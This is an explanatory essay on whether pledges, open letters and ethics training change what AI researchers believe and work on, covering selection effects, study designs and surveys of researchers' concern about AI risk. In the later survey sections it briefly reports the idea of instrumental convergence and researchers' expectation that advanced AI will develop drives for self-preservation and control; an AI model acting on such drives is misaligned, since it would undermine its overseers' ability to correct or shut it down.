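# Do ethical pledges and ethics training change what AI researchers think and work on?

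## The claim that pledges change research, and the terms it uses

Campaign groups ask artificial intelligence (AI) researchers to sign open letters about the technology's dangers, conferences draw up principles for them to endorse, and universities teach them ethics. The hope is that researchers who sign or study such texts will take the risks of their work more seriously, and will then pick safer projects or drop dangerous ones. Laws and funding rules can also steer research, but they have to work on people who may not want to comply, whereas pledges and courses are meant to change what researchers want to do.

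### Baum's case for changing what researchers want

Baum (2017) put this idea into academic form in *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence*. He distinguished the technical problem of finding AI designs that are safe and good for society from the social problem of getting developers to use them, which is the subject of his paper. He thought people in the AI field at the time cared mainly about making systems more capable.

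Baum divided the available measures into extrinsic and intrinsic ones. Extrinsic measures are outside constraints and incentives, such as a government forbidding a design or an institution rewarding one. They generally rest on the assumption that developers would otherwise choose differently, so somebody has to check compliance and punish breaches. Intrinsic measures make developers want to choose beneficial designs, and Baum gave four examples. AI communities can cultivate social norms that favour beneficial work, people whom developers respect can advocate for it, campaigners can present beneficial AI as attractive, and critics can stigmatise AI that is not beneficial. Stigma fits this category least well, because a colleague's disapproval is also an outside penalty, even if it later changes what a researcher wants. Compulsory ethics training is also a mixed case, because a university imposes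 it to change what students want.

Baum saw rules and motives as compatible. In his view, how researchers react to a rule imposed by outsiders can decide whether it succeeds. He noted that laws requiring dog owners to clean up after their dogs generally work, although the authorities rarely enforce them. Other rules backfire, and his example is a constitutional amendment against flag burning. Some people believe it would lead to more flag burning, because the act would become a protest against the repression of free speech. But this example rests on a belief about an amendment that never passed, so it doesn't show how often imposed rules backfire, in AI laboratories or anywhere else.

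Baum acknowledged that little research existed on how to promote beneficial AI, so he argued by analogy from fields with more evidence, such as environmental protection. The analogy has some force because people in both fields weigh their own convenience against a harm that falls mostly on others. It is weaker for a decision such as leaving a project, because a doctoral student may need a new supervisor, a new grant and another year to do so, whereas a household can save water through small, repeated choices that need nobody else's agreement.

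Psychologists use the same two terms slightly differently. *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior* (2024) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is enjoyable in itself, and extrinsic motivation as doing it for a separate outcome. The paper cites general research linking intrinsic motivation to greater persistence and better performance. This supports Baum only in part, since a researcher who turns down a well-paid project on principle may want to do so without enjoying it. The paper also draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people are more intrinsically motivated by activities that meet their needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness. If so, a pledge that researchers choose freely might motivate them more than a course their employer requires, but this is an inference that nobody has shown to hold for AI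 researchers.

### The argument in four premises

Baum's case is about motives. Getting from a changed motive to a changed field takes further steps, and the full claim has four premises:

1. A pledge or a course of training raises researchers' awareness of a risk, or their concern about it.
2. That concern, or the promise itself, alters their decisions.
3. The altered decisions include which projects they work on, and not only how they word things.
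4. Enough researchers choose differently to change what the field studies, because others do not simply take up the work they decline.

Awareness means knowing that people claim a risk exists and what their argument for it is. Concern means judging the risk serious enough to deserve action. A researcher can be aware without being concerned, for example if they know the argument that humans could lose control of advanced AI but think it is a poor one. An ethics lecture can therefore teach researchers about a risk without making them more concerned about it. The opening premise is false if awareness and concern are the same after signing or training as before. It is also false if signers worry more than non-signers only because worried people are more likely to sign, and a survey that compares the two groups once cannot rule this out.

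A pledge could change researchers' decisions by making them more concerned or by binding them to a promise. Someone who was already worried may learn nothing from signing a pledge but feel bound by it later, perhaps through cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own stated view. A pledge could therefore work without changing anyone's mind. Ethics training normally involves no promise, so its effect on decisions depends on whether it makes students more concerned. Neither concern nor a promise would affect decisions if concerned researchers decided just as unconcerned ones do in similar jobs, and if people who had made a promise behaved like equally concerned people who had not.

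Project choice is the decision to start, refuse, change or leave a piece of research. A team that adds a paragraph on social impact to its paper, or the word "safe" to its grant proposal, but runs the same experiments has changed only how it describes its research. If pledges and training only have effects of this sort, the premise that they change project choice is false. Testing that premise requires records of which grants researchers applied for, which jobs they left and what they stopped building.

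Replacement happens when another researcher takes up work that someone has declined. If every refused grant goes to the next applicant, the field studies what it would have studied anyway. Refusals can still have some effect if replacement is only partial, because the next applicant may be slower or less able, or the funder may have to pay more. The number of refusals also matters, but a large number doesn't guarantee an effect. For example, 6,500 scientists had pledged by 1986 to refuse money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile-defence programme, yet both supporters and opponents thought the pledges were unlikely to cripple it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*.

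Some invented figures show how quickly an effect can shrink along this chain. Suppose 1,000 researchers sign a pledge and 300 of them become more concerned. Sixty of the 300 change some decision, 20 of the 60 change what they work on, and other people take up 15 of the 20 abandoned projects. The field then has only five fewer projects of the kind the organisers oppose, although they can report 1,000 signatures. The real proportions could be far better, and a refusal by someone with rare skills might count for more than one project. But nobody can work out the later figures from the number of signatures alone.

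### Endorsements, calls on others and pledges

Whether signers have made any promise depends on the wording of what they signed. A pledge is a stated promise about the signer's own future conduct, such as refusing a kind of work or funding. An endorsement is a signature under principles or a warning that commits the signer to no particular act. A call on others is a signed request that governments, companies or colleagues do something. Of the three, only a pledge can be broken by a signer who keeps working exactly as before.

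The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are an endorsement by this test. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies and paid for part of Baum's research, coordinated them around a conference at Asilomar in California. The 23 principles cover research, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The first is that the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". Another is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. All but one of the principles use "should" or "must", usually with AI systems, research or society at large as the subject. The exception is a principle on responsibility, under which the designers and builders of advanced AI "are stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and have a responsibility to shape them. This principle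 comes closest to addressing individual researchers, but it doesn't specify any action they must take. A signer whose team cuts corners could be accused of inconsistency, but not of breaking a promise.

The Future of Life Institute counts 5,720 signatures on the principles, though a breakdown on the same page adds up to less, with 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others. None of the signatories committed to doing anything, so the principles could affect their projects only by raising their concern or changing what they expect of one another.

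The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is a call for others to act. The signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. The statement does not name who should impose the prohibition, though governments are the obvious candidates. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said he wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence "to the point where the U.S. government just steps in", as quoted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*.

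The Future of Life Institute counts among the signers AI researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which build the most advanced systems. A researcher who signs and goes on training larger models is not necessarily a hypocrite. If someone else would take over the work of any one researcher who refused, a rule that binds everybody may be the only thing worth asking for, and a person can sincerely want that rule while seeing no point in stopping before others do. But an outsider cannot distinguish this signer from one who likes the sentiment and would resist the rule.

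An earlier letter from the same institute shows that what people call for can be very different from what they do. In March 2023 its signers called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. None of the major companies did so, Castanet reports, and Elon Musk, the most prominent signer, was quietly founding a competing AI company at the time.

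One has to go back to the SDI dispute for a plain example of a pledge. In a petition text on the American Physical Society's website, science and engineering faculty promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". A signer who took the money would have broken that promise, and grant records could in principle reveal it. But a signer can keep a pledge without giving anything up. A discussion question in the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public* concerns a beginning graduate student who is supported by a supervisor's grant from another agency and will hardly need to apply for funds for years. Is it misleading for that student to renounce money they never meant to seek? The wording of a pledge is enough to tell whether a signer could break it, but what the signer gives up by keeping it depends on their circumstances.

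AI has at least one text that is partly of this type. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* of 2018, the signers call upon governments to create strong norms and laws against weapons that select and kill people without human control. They also promise that "we will neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, announced it for the institute as a step from "voicing concerns" to "concrete action". More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed. The wording does commit signers to action, but it is less clear how much the pledge required of them, because many AI researchers have never worked on anything close to a weapons project. "Support" is also hard to define. A researcher who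 publishes a better method for recognising objects in video may unknowingly help a weapons maker, and reasonable people would disagree about whether that breaches the pledge.

Most of the other well-known texts don't commit signers to anything in their own work. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy group, is an endorsement. Its signers acknowledged that AI poses a risk of extinction, as the group recalls in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The petition "Pacing the Frontier", signed in July 2026 by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, is a call on others. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's head of research and the chief scientist at Meta AI, according to The Standard's *AI industry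 slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. They have unusual power over which projects go ahead, but in the request itself they promised nothing about their own projects.

A text's label is a poor guide to what its signers promise. On the website of Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a 2026 campaign by online video creators, the link to the signature form reads "Skip to the pledge", but signers "call for a global slowdown through international agreements". Signers of Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration also from 2026, support a list of principles and call on governments and technology companies to act on them. Of these eight AI texts, only the weapons pledge contains a promise about the signer's own conduct. These prominent texts are not a systematic sample, and small groups of researchers may have made stricter promises with less publicity.

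### Signatures and professional norms

Endorsements and calls bind no one, but they might still change research through a professional norm, which is a shared expectation among members of a profession about how to act, backed by approval or disapproval. Such norms are the first item on Baum's list of intrinsic measures. The organisers of the superintelligence statement have a similar aim. They write that they want to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A widely held opinion becomes common knowledge when each person knows that the others hold it, and knows that they know this too. A researcher may keep doubts private while they seem eccentric, and a long list of names could change that. The commentator Zvi defended the statement on this ground in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and argued that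 creating common knowledge need not involve asking for any particular policy.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on who signs. Prince Harry, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the actor Stephen Fry signed the superintelligence statement alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. Such a broad list helps persuade politicians. But an AI researcher deciding whether to join a project has more reason to care what collaborators, reviewers and future employers will think, and most of the 71,000 signatures are no evidence of that. Evidence of a new professional norm would have to show that researchers, including those who never signed, now expect colleagues to refuse certain work and think less of those who accept it.

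## What a signature shows about the person who signs

Suppose someone surveys AI researchers a year after a pledge and finds that signers are more likely than non-signers to do safety research, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them. The signers may have differed from the non-signers before anyone signed. Such a difference, called a selection effect, can produce a large gap even if the pledge changed nothing, so the survey would not prove that the pledge worked.

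### A gap that signing did not cause

Take an invented field of 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are concerned about the risks of AI. A pledge goes round, and 60% of the concerned researchers sign it. So do 5% of the other 800, perhaps because a friend asked them to. That makes 160 signers. Suppose also that 30% of the concerned researchers and 3% of the rest do safety research, whether or not they sign. On average, the numbers come out like this:

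| | Signers | Of whom do safety research | Non-signers | Of whom do safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 120 | 36 | 80 | 24 |
| Not concerned | 40 | 1.2 | 760 | 22.8 |
| All | 160 | 37.2 (23%) | 840 | 46.8 (6%) |

Signers are about four times as likely as non-signers to do safety research, even though signing has no effect on anyone's work. The gap exists because three quarters of signers are concerned, compared with fewer than one in ten non-signers. A survey can't distinguish this field from one where people sign at random and signing itself raises the share doing safety research from 6% to 23%.

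One remedy is to compare concerned signers with concerned non-signers. This works perfectly in the example, where 30% of both groups do safety research, but real surveys measure concern more crudely. People who tick "very concerned" may be mildly or deeply worried, and the deeply worried are probably more likely both to sign and to change jobs. If surveyors ask about concern only after people have signed, the pledge may already have affected the answers, and adjusting for them could hide a real effect. Differences other than concern matter too, since a tenured professor can sign a letter and pick a new topic more easily than a company employee can.

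### Designs that could isolate an effect

The cleanest solution is to assign the pledge at random. With enough participants, both groups then contain about the same mix of worried and unworried people, and any later difference beyond chance is due to the pledge. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2025) did this with 21,506 online participants in Britain and the United States in *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*. Participants took one of 21 honesty oaths, or none, and then played a tax-evasion game with real incentives. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. So a promise can change what people do, at least in a game, and the wording seems to matter.

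It would be much harder to run this experiment on research pledges. Nobody can order a scientist to sincerely promise to refuse military funding. Some scientists randomly assigned to sign will decline, and dropping them from the analysis would bring back the selection effect. The experimenters could recruit only people willing to accept either assignment, but those people would probably lack strong views, or the pledge would have to be so mild that nobody objects to it. The outcome is also a problem, because a researcher who leaves a project may lose years of work, whereas cheating in a game affects only a small payment.

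A more practical option is to randomise the invitation. The organisers would invite a random half of a list of researchers to sign, and later compare everyone they invited with everyone they did not. They must include the invited people who refused, because leaving them out would again mean comparing mostly worried people with a mixed group.

This design needs a great many people. Say the organisers invite 500 of the 1,000 researchers in the invented field and stop the other 500 from signing. About 80 of the invited researchers sign. If signing raises the share of signers who do safety research by ten percentage points, that adds eight people, so the invited group ends up with about 50 safety researchers and the other group with 42. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need roughly 5,000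 researchers in each group, which is more than many specialities have.

Researchers talk to each other, so the uninvited half may hear about the pledge. Randomising whole departments would reduce this but leave fewer independent units to compare. An invitation may also change the minds of people who read it and don't sign, in which case the comparison still measures the effect of the campaign, but not the effect of signing.

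Medicine has a trial close to this design, reported in *Prescriber Commitment Posters to Increase Prudent Antibiotic Prescribing in English General Practice* (Sallis, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2020). The trial randomised 196 units, most of them single practices, into three groups. One carried on as usual, one received posters showing doctors' names, photographs and commitment to careful prescribing, and one received the posters plus a telephone message for patients. Nearly 80% of the doctors in the poster groups opted in. The analysis covered all the practices, including 18 that dropped out before the start, and the outcome came from dispensing records rather than the doctors' own accounts.

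The posters alone had no detectable effect. The estimated difference was about six more antibiotic items per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from ten fewer to 21 more, against an average of 463 before the trial, so a large benefit looks unlikely. An earlier American trial of similar posters had found a drop of almost 20 percentage points in unnecessary prescribing. That trial involved only 14 clinicians, and the review *Antimicrobial stewardship in the primary care setting* points out that the clinics had volunteered and were highly motivated. Randomisation makes the groups within a trial comparable, but volunteers may still differ from the rest of their profession.

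The two trials also differed in how much the doctors had to do. The American clinicians signed their posters, and a coordinator visited them to take photographs and obtain consent. The English researchers did not ask for signatures and could not be sure that each doctor had read the poster, since someone else in the practice might have dealt with it. Their result suggests that mass commitments requiring little effort don't work well, but it is weaker evidence about promises that people read and sign themselves.

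When randomisation isn't possible, researchers can measure signers and similar non-signers before and after the pledge and compare how much each group changed. This removes the effect of fixed differences between the groups, such as a lifelong interest in ethics. The first measurement must be taken before the pledge becomes public, and the method fails if signers were already changing when they signed. For example, a researcher might read an alarming paper in March, sign a pledge in April and move to safety research in September. A survey in January would have recorded her as unconcerned, so researchers using this method would wrongly attribute her change to the pledge instead of the paper.

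Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of that rise the talk caused. About 180 people attended, but only 89 could be matched across both polls, and eight of those were faculty or academic researchers. The respondents had chosen to attend, and they knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Polling a second audience before and after a talk on another subject would show how far answers drift when people are asked the same question twice. It wouldn't show how much of the rise came from a wish to please the speaker, because the second audience would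 have no reason to give higher numbers. Records of what people did afterwards would help with that, but Kestin and Soares asked only for opinions.

### Why people signed the 2023 Pause Letter

None of these designs shows why people sign, which requires asking them. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked people why they had signed the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The Pause Letter, as it became known, gathered over 50,000 signatures in under two months. The institute had directly approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before publishing it. In its questions and answers about the letter, the institute explained that the pause concerned only the largest developers' most advanced training runs. Few signatories had such a run to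 pause, so nearly all of them were calling on others to act.

Struckman and Kupiec sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly all the early signatories at MIT. They received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through questionnaires. The respondents included retired academics, company heads and law professors as well as working AI researchers. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and the interviewees approved how it represented them.

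Hardly any of these signatories expected a pause when they signed. Some wanted to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down, because a firm that slows down alone may lose to its competitors. Others hoped to push regulators into acting. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, thought a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Many wanted the public to pay attention, and Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy with that even if the moratorium failed.

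The respondents also disagreed with much of what they had signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said he had weighed up the text and found that its sentiment matched his views on average.

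Although the letter is best known for its warnings about losing control of AI, most respondents did not share its apocalyptic fears. They worried more about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few large companies. James Koppel, a software researcher, was an exception. He argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build more powerful systems. All the respondents thought companies were developing AI too fast, but in a summary for Communications of the ACM, Struckman and Kupiec wrote that many interviewees neither expected nor advocated a pause.

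These interviews show signs of a selection effect. Winfield already held a chair in robot ethics and Kwon already worked on model reliability, so a survey that counted them as signers doing socially responsible research would be counting work they had chosen before they signed. Chuck Anderson, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, said he had worried about the state of AI research for years. A few cases can't show how common this was. The questionnaires had no question about whether signers had changed their own projects, and most of the interviews took place four to seven weeks after publication, too soon for most people to have done so.

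The sample may also make signers look more thoughtful than they typically are, because about three quarters of those contacted did not reply, and people with thoughtful reasons for signing are probably more willing to discuss them. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts accusations that prominent signatories of the 2023 open letters wanted to shut out competitors for financial gain. Interviews are a poor way to test this, because someone who signed for commercial advantage is unlikely to admit it. Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed also had no AI company to protect.

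### What colleagues can learn from a cheap signature

Signing an open letter takes a minute and usually requires no sacrifice, but a signature is still evidence of what the signer thinks if people who hold the letter's view sign more often than people who don't. In the invented field, a researcher picked at random has a 20% chance of being concerned, and a signer has a 75% chance. If signing became so fashionable that 40% of the unconcerned researchers did it too, the figure for signers would fall to 27%, and a signature would be only weak evidence of concern.

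Asking signers to give up more also has a drawback. Suppose 200 researchers are concerned, and a pledge to give up a large grant attracts 20 of them and nobody else. Every signer is concerned, but the list misses the other 180. A demanding pledge is better evidence about each person who signs, while an easy one may give a better idea of how many people agree. Even signing an open letter carries risks for some people. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the open letter's signatures, 267 of the 1,134 AI company employees had signed anonymously.

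Colleagues can learn from a list of signatories only if they don't already know what the others think. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked 327 active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for their own opinions and for a guess at how many of their peers agreed. Some guesses were far off. Respondents expected 47% of their peers to believe that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also guessed that 59% thought ethics and scientific progress can conflict, when the true figure was 74%.

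However, they were roughly right that opinion was divided on whether artificial general intelligence should be a priority for the field, so signatures would have had little to correct in 2022. The survey reached only about 5% of the researchers it was aimed at, and it predates both ChatGPT and the Pause Letter, so colleagues may judge each other's views better or worse today.

A list of names is also an awkward measure of opinion, because nobody knows how many people read the text and declined to sign. Some of them may share the concern but think the proposed remedy useless. Signers can also interpret the same words differently. The 2025 superintelligence statement calls for a "prohibition", but The Decoder reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". A survey of a random sample, with separate questions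 about the risk and the remedy, would avoid most of these problems.

A short list of signatories might even discourage others from signing. Keane and Nickerson (2017), in *When Reports Depress Rather Than Inspire*, sent letters to young Latino voters in Colorado before the 2008 election. Telling them that only 20% of their group had voted in 2006 reduced turnout compared with sending no letter. Voting is very different from research, but learning that only three of 400 people in a laboratory have signed could similarly discourage their colleagues.

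A public list of signatories gives names, which an anonymous survey cannot. A doctoral student who fears that safety research would harm their career learns more from seeing two possible supervisors on such a list than from a percentage for the whole field. But the student would still need to ask what the supervisors meant by signing. Vardi's signature, for example, did not show that he mostly disagreed with the letter and signed it because he thought AI was too important to leave to the free market.

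## How concerned AI researchers are, and what has changed their minds

The organisers of a pledge can't tell whether it has made AI researchers more concerned unless they know how concerned the researchers were before. Surveys suggest that many researchers already take the risk of catastrophe seriously but disagree about what to do. There is much less evidence on what has changed their minds.

### Present levels of concern

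AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

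The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The average answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. Kestin and Soares note that in the 2023 survey the average was 16.2% and the median was 5%.

Concern probably rose a little between the two surveys, but it didn't double as the median did. The average rose by only about two percentage points. Small changes in the answers can move the median a long way, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question in the later survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have been below 10%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

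Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer than the rest. In an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond, a survey figure of 40% could correspond to a true figure of 20%. On the same assumption, the 51% from the latest survey would fall to about 26%. Christiano was illustrating a possibility, and he asked others for evidence on the real size of the bias. The survey's leader argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings, but measuring this bias directly would require answers from people who ignored the invitation.

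Giving a 10% chance of disaster also doesn't show that someone thinks the risk deserves action. How concerned the field looks depends heavily on the question:

| What AI Impacts' respondents said in December 2024 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI making false information easier to spread deserves substantial or extreme concern | 83% |
| There should be more or much more AI safety research | 72% |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% |
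| Powerful AI with badly set goals deserves substantial or extreme concern | 46% |
| They would be most optimistic if global AI development were slower | 34% |

Another 34% said faster development would make them most optimistic, and 29% chose the current pace. Most of these respondents would therefore support a call for more safety research, but they would split roughly into thirds over a call to slow down. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can consider extinction a real possibility and still worry more about deepfakes.

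Support for safety research was already high before chatbots became popular. In autumn 2019, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Of those asked about AI safety, 68% wanted it to have more priority than it had at the time, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016.

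Part of that increase may be due to a change of definition. The 2016 survey described safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities, and its examples included long-term existential risks. The 2019 definition covered making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following their operators' intentions, which many engineers would support without thinking about extinction. Safety research also grew between 2019 and 2024, so a researcher who wanted more of it in both years may have wanted a larger total the second time. The small difference between 68% and 72% is therefore weak evidence about whether concern changed over those five years.

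Zhang and colleagues found stronger feelings about particular uses of AI. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Asked what they would do if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign. But they were predicting how they would act in a situation most of them had probably never faced, and their answers committed them to nothing.

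Surveys of published authors probably miss many of the people who build the most advanced systems, because the leading companies now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts sampled. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in AI capabilities. This suggests that a sample with more company researchers might be more worried about explosive growth, although 25 prominent people are too few to establish it.

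Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considered absurdly high. But Palisade admits that it found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews therefore show that some people inside these companies are very worried, but not what share of the staff agrees with them.

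*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study of 272 international AI experts. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% probability of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if development continued as usual. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, which is a far lower bar than extinction. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants usually answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. This helps them learn from each other, but it may also push them towards agreement.

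### Familiarity with the arguments

If some researchers are unconcerned because they haven't come across the arguments about AI risk, training that explains those arguments could make them more concerned. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this unfamiliarity in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and estimated the response rate at 10%. The 111 respondents were mainly academics. About a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

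Of these respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Because these figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Those answers can be consistent, since a person can think the risk deserves some attention and also think campaigners exaggerate it. Still, a survey or pledge that used only the first, milder statement would make this group look more worried than it was.

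Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms from the safety literature, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The alignment problem is the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests, and 47% knew it well or fairly well. Only 23% said the same of scalable oversight, which means keeping control of systems as they become more capable than the people checking them. Only 21% said it of instrumental convergence, the idea that intelligent systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals are. The paper's abstract wrongly presents the 21% as the share who had heard of the term at all.

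People who knew more of this vocabulary were somewhat less likely to dismiss the risks. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with agreement that the risks are overstated, which means it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Familiarity with the three terms was barely related to the view that researchers should be concerned, with correlations from −0.06 to 0.09. Field concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it, but these correlations are too weak to support that conclusion on their own.

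Even a strong correlation would not establish which factor causes the other. Learning about instrumental convergence may make researchers more worried, but researchers who are already worried are also more likely to read papers that use the term. A researcher's job could also explain both the worry and the familiarity with the term. Safety researchers must know the vocabulary for their work, and many probably chose that work because they were worried. In Field's sample, they disagreed much more strongly than academics that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale of agreement. Ten safety researchers in a sample of 111 could produce much of the correlation, which would be easy to check by repeating the calculation without them.

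People can also know an argument without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI. At least some respondents had therefore reached this conclusion with little or no familiarity with the term, perhaps through their own reasoning or from science fiction.

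*Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) found that American AI scientists who read social-science research on AI were more likely to want citizens, users and civic groups to have a say in regulation. Here too, the reading may have changed their views, or scientists who already held these views may be more likely to read social science.

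### Attempts to change researchers' minds

Presenting an argument to people can show whether hearing it makes them more concerned. Vael Gates did this on an unusually large scale in February and March 2022, interviewing 97 AI researchers about the standard arguments for risk from advanced AI. Gates selected 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. For example, Gates asked what they thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The researchers gave their objections and then discussed them with Gates.

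About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. They disagreed about whether the arguments were valid. Some doubters expected engineers to solve such problems during normal development, or to catch them in testing before release. Others thought that governments, AI companies or somebody else were already handling them.

Gates contacted the interviewees again after five to six months, and 95% responded. Of the participants, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to take new action at work. If these percentages refer to the people who responded, they represent about 47 and 14 people. The follow-up ended before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the release can't explain the answers.

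These are striking results for a single conversation, and few surveys get such a high response rate. But there was no comparison group, and the only evidence is what the researchers said about themselves. People are not very good at identifying what changed their beliefs. A researcher who grew more worried after reading about new language models that spring might have credited the interview, especially when the interviewer was asking. A lasting effect on someone's beliefs could also mean they became less concerned, because a person who rehearses their objections for an hour may end up more confident in them. And "new action" could mean anything from reading a paper to starting a research project.

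In the interviews, 55 researchers also discussed whether they would want to work on alignment, and 13 were potentially interested. The true proportion was probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or better incentives. Many of those who weren't interested said they had other priorities and skills, and that the problem wasn't theirs to address.

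Gates and Collin Burns later ran a pilot study of which texts about AI risk appeal to machine-learning researchers. They asked 28 randomly selected conference authors to rate how much they liked each of a selection of introductory texts, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The researchers preferred technical texts, which were mostly by other machine-learning researchers. A series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, ranked highest. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which people already worried about AI risk often recommend, ranked lowest. In their comments, participants complained about philosophical approaches and speculation, and asked for empirical evidence.

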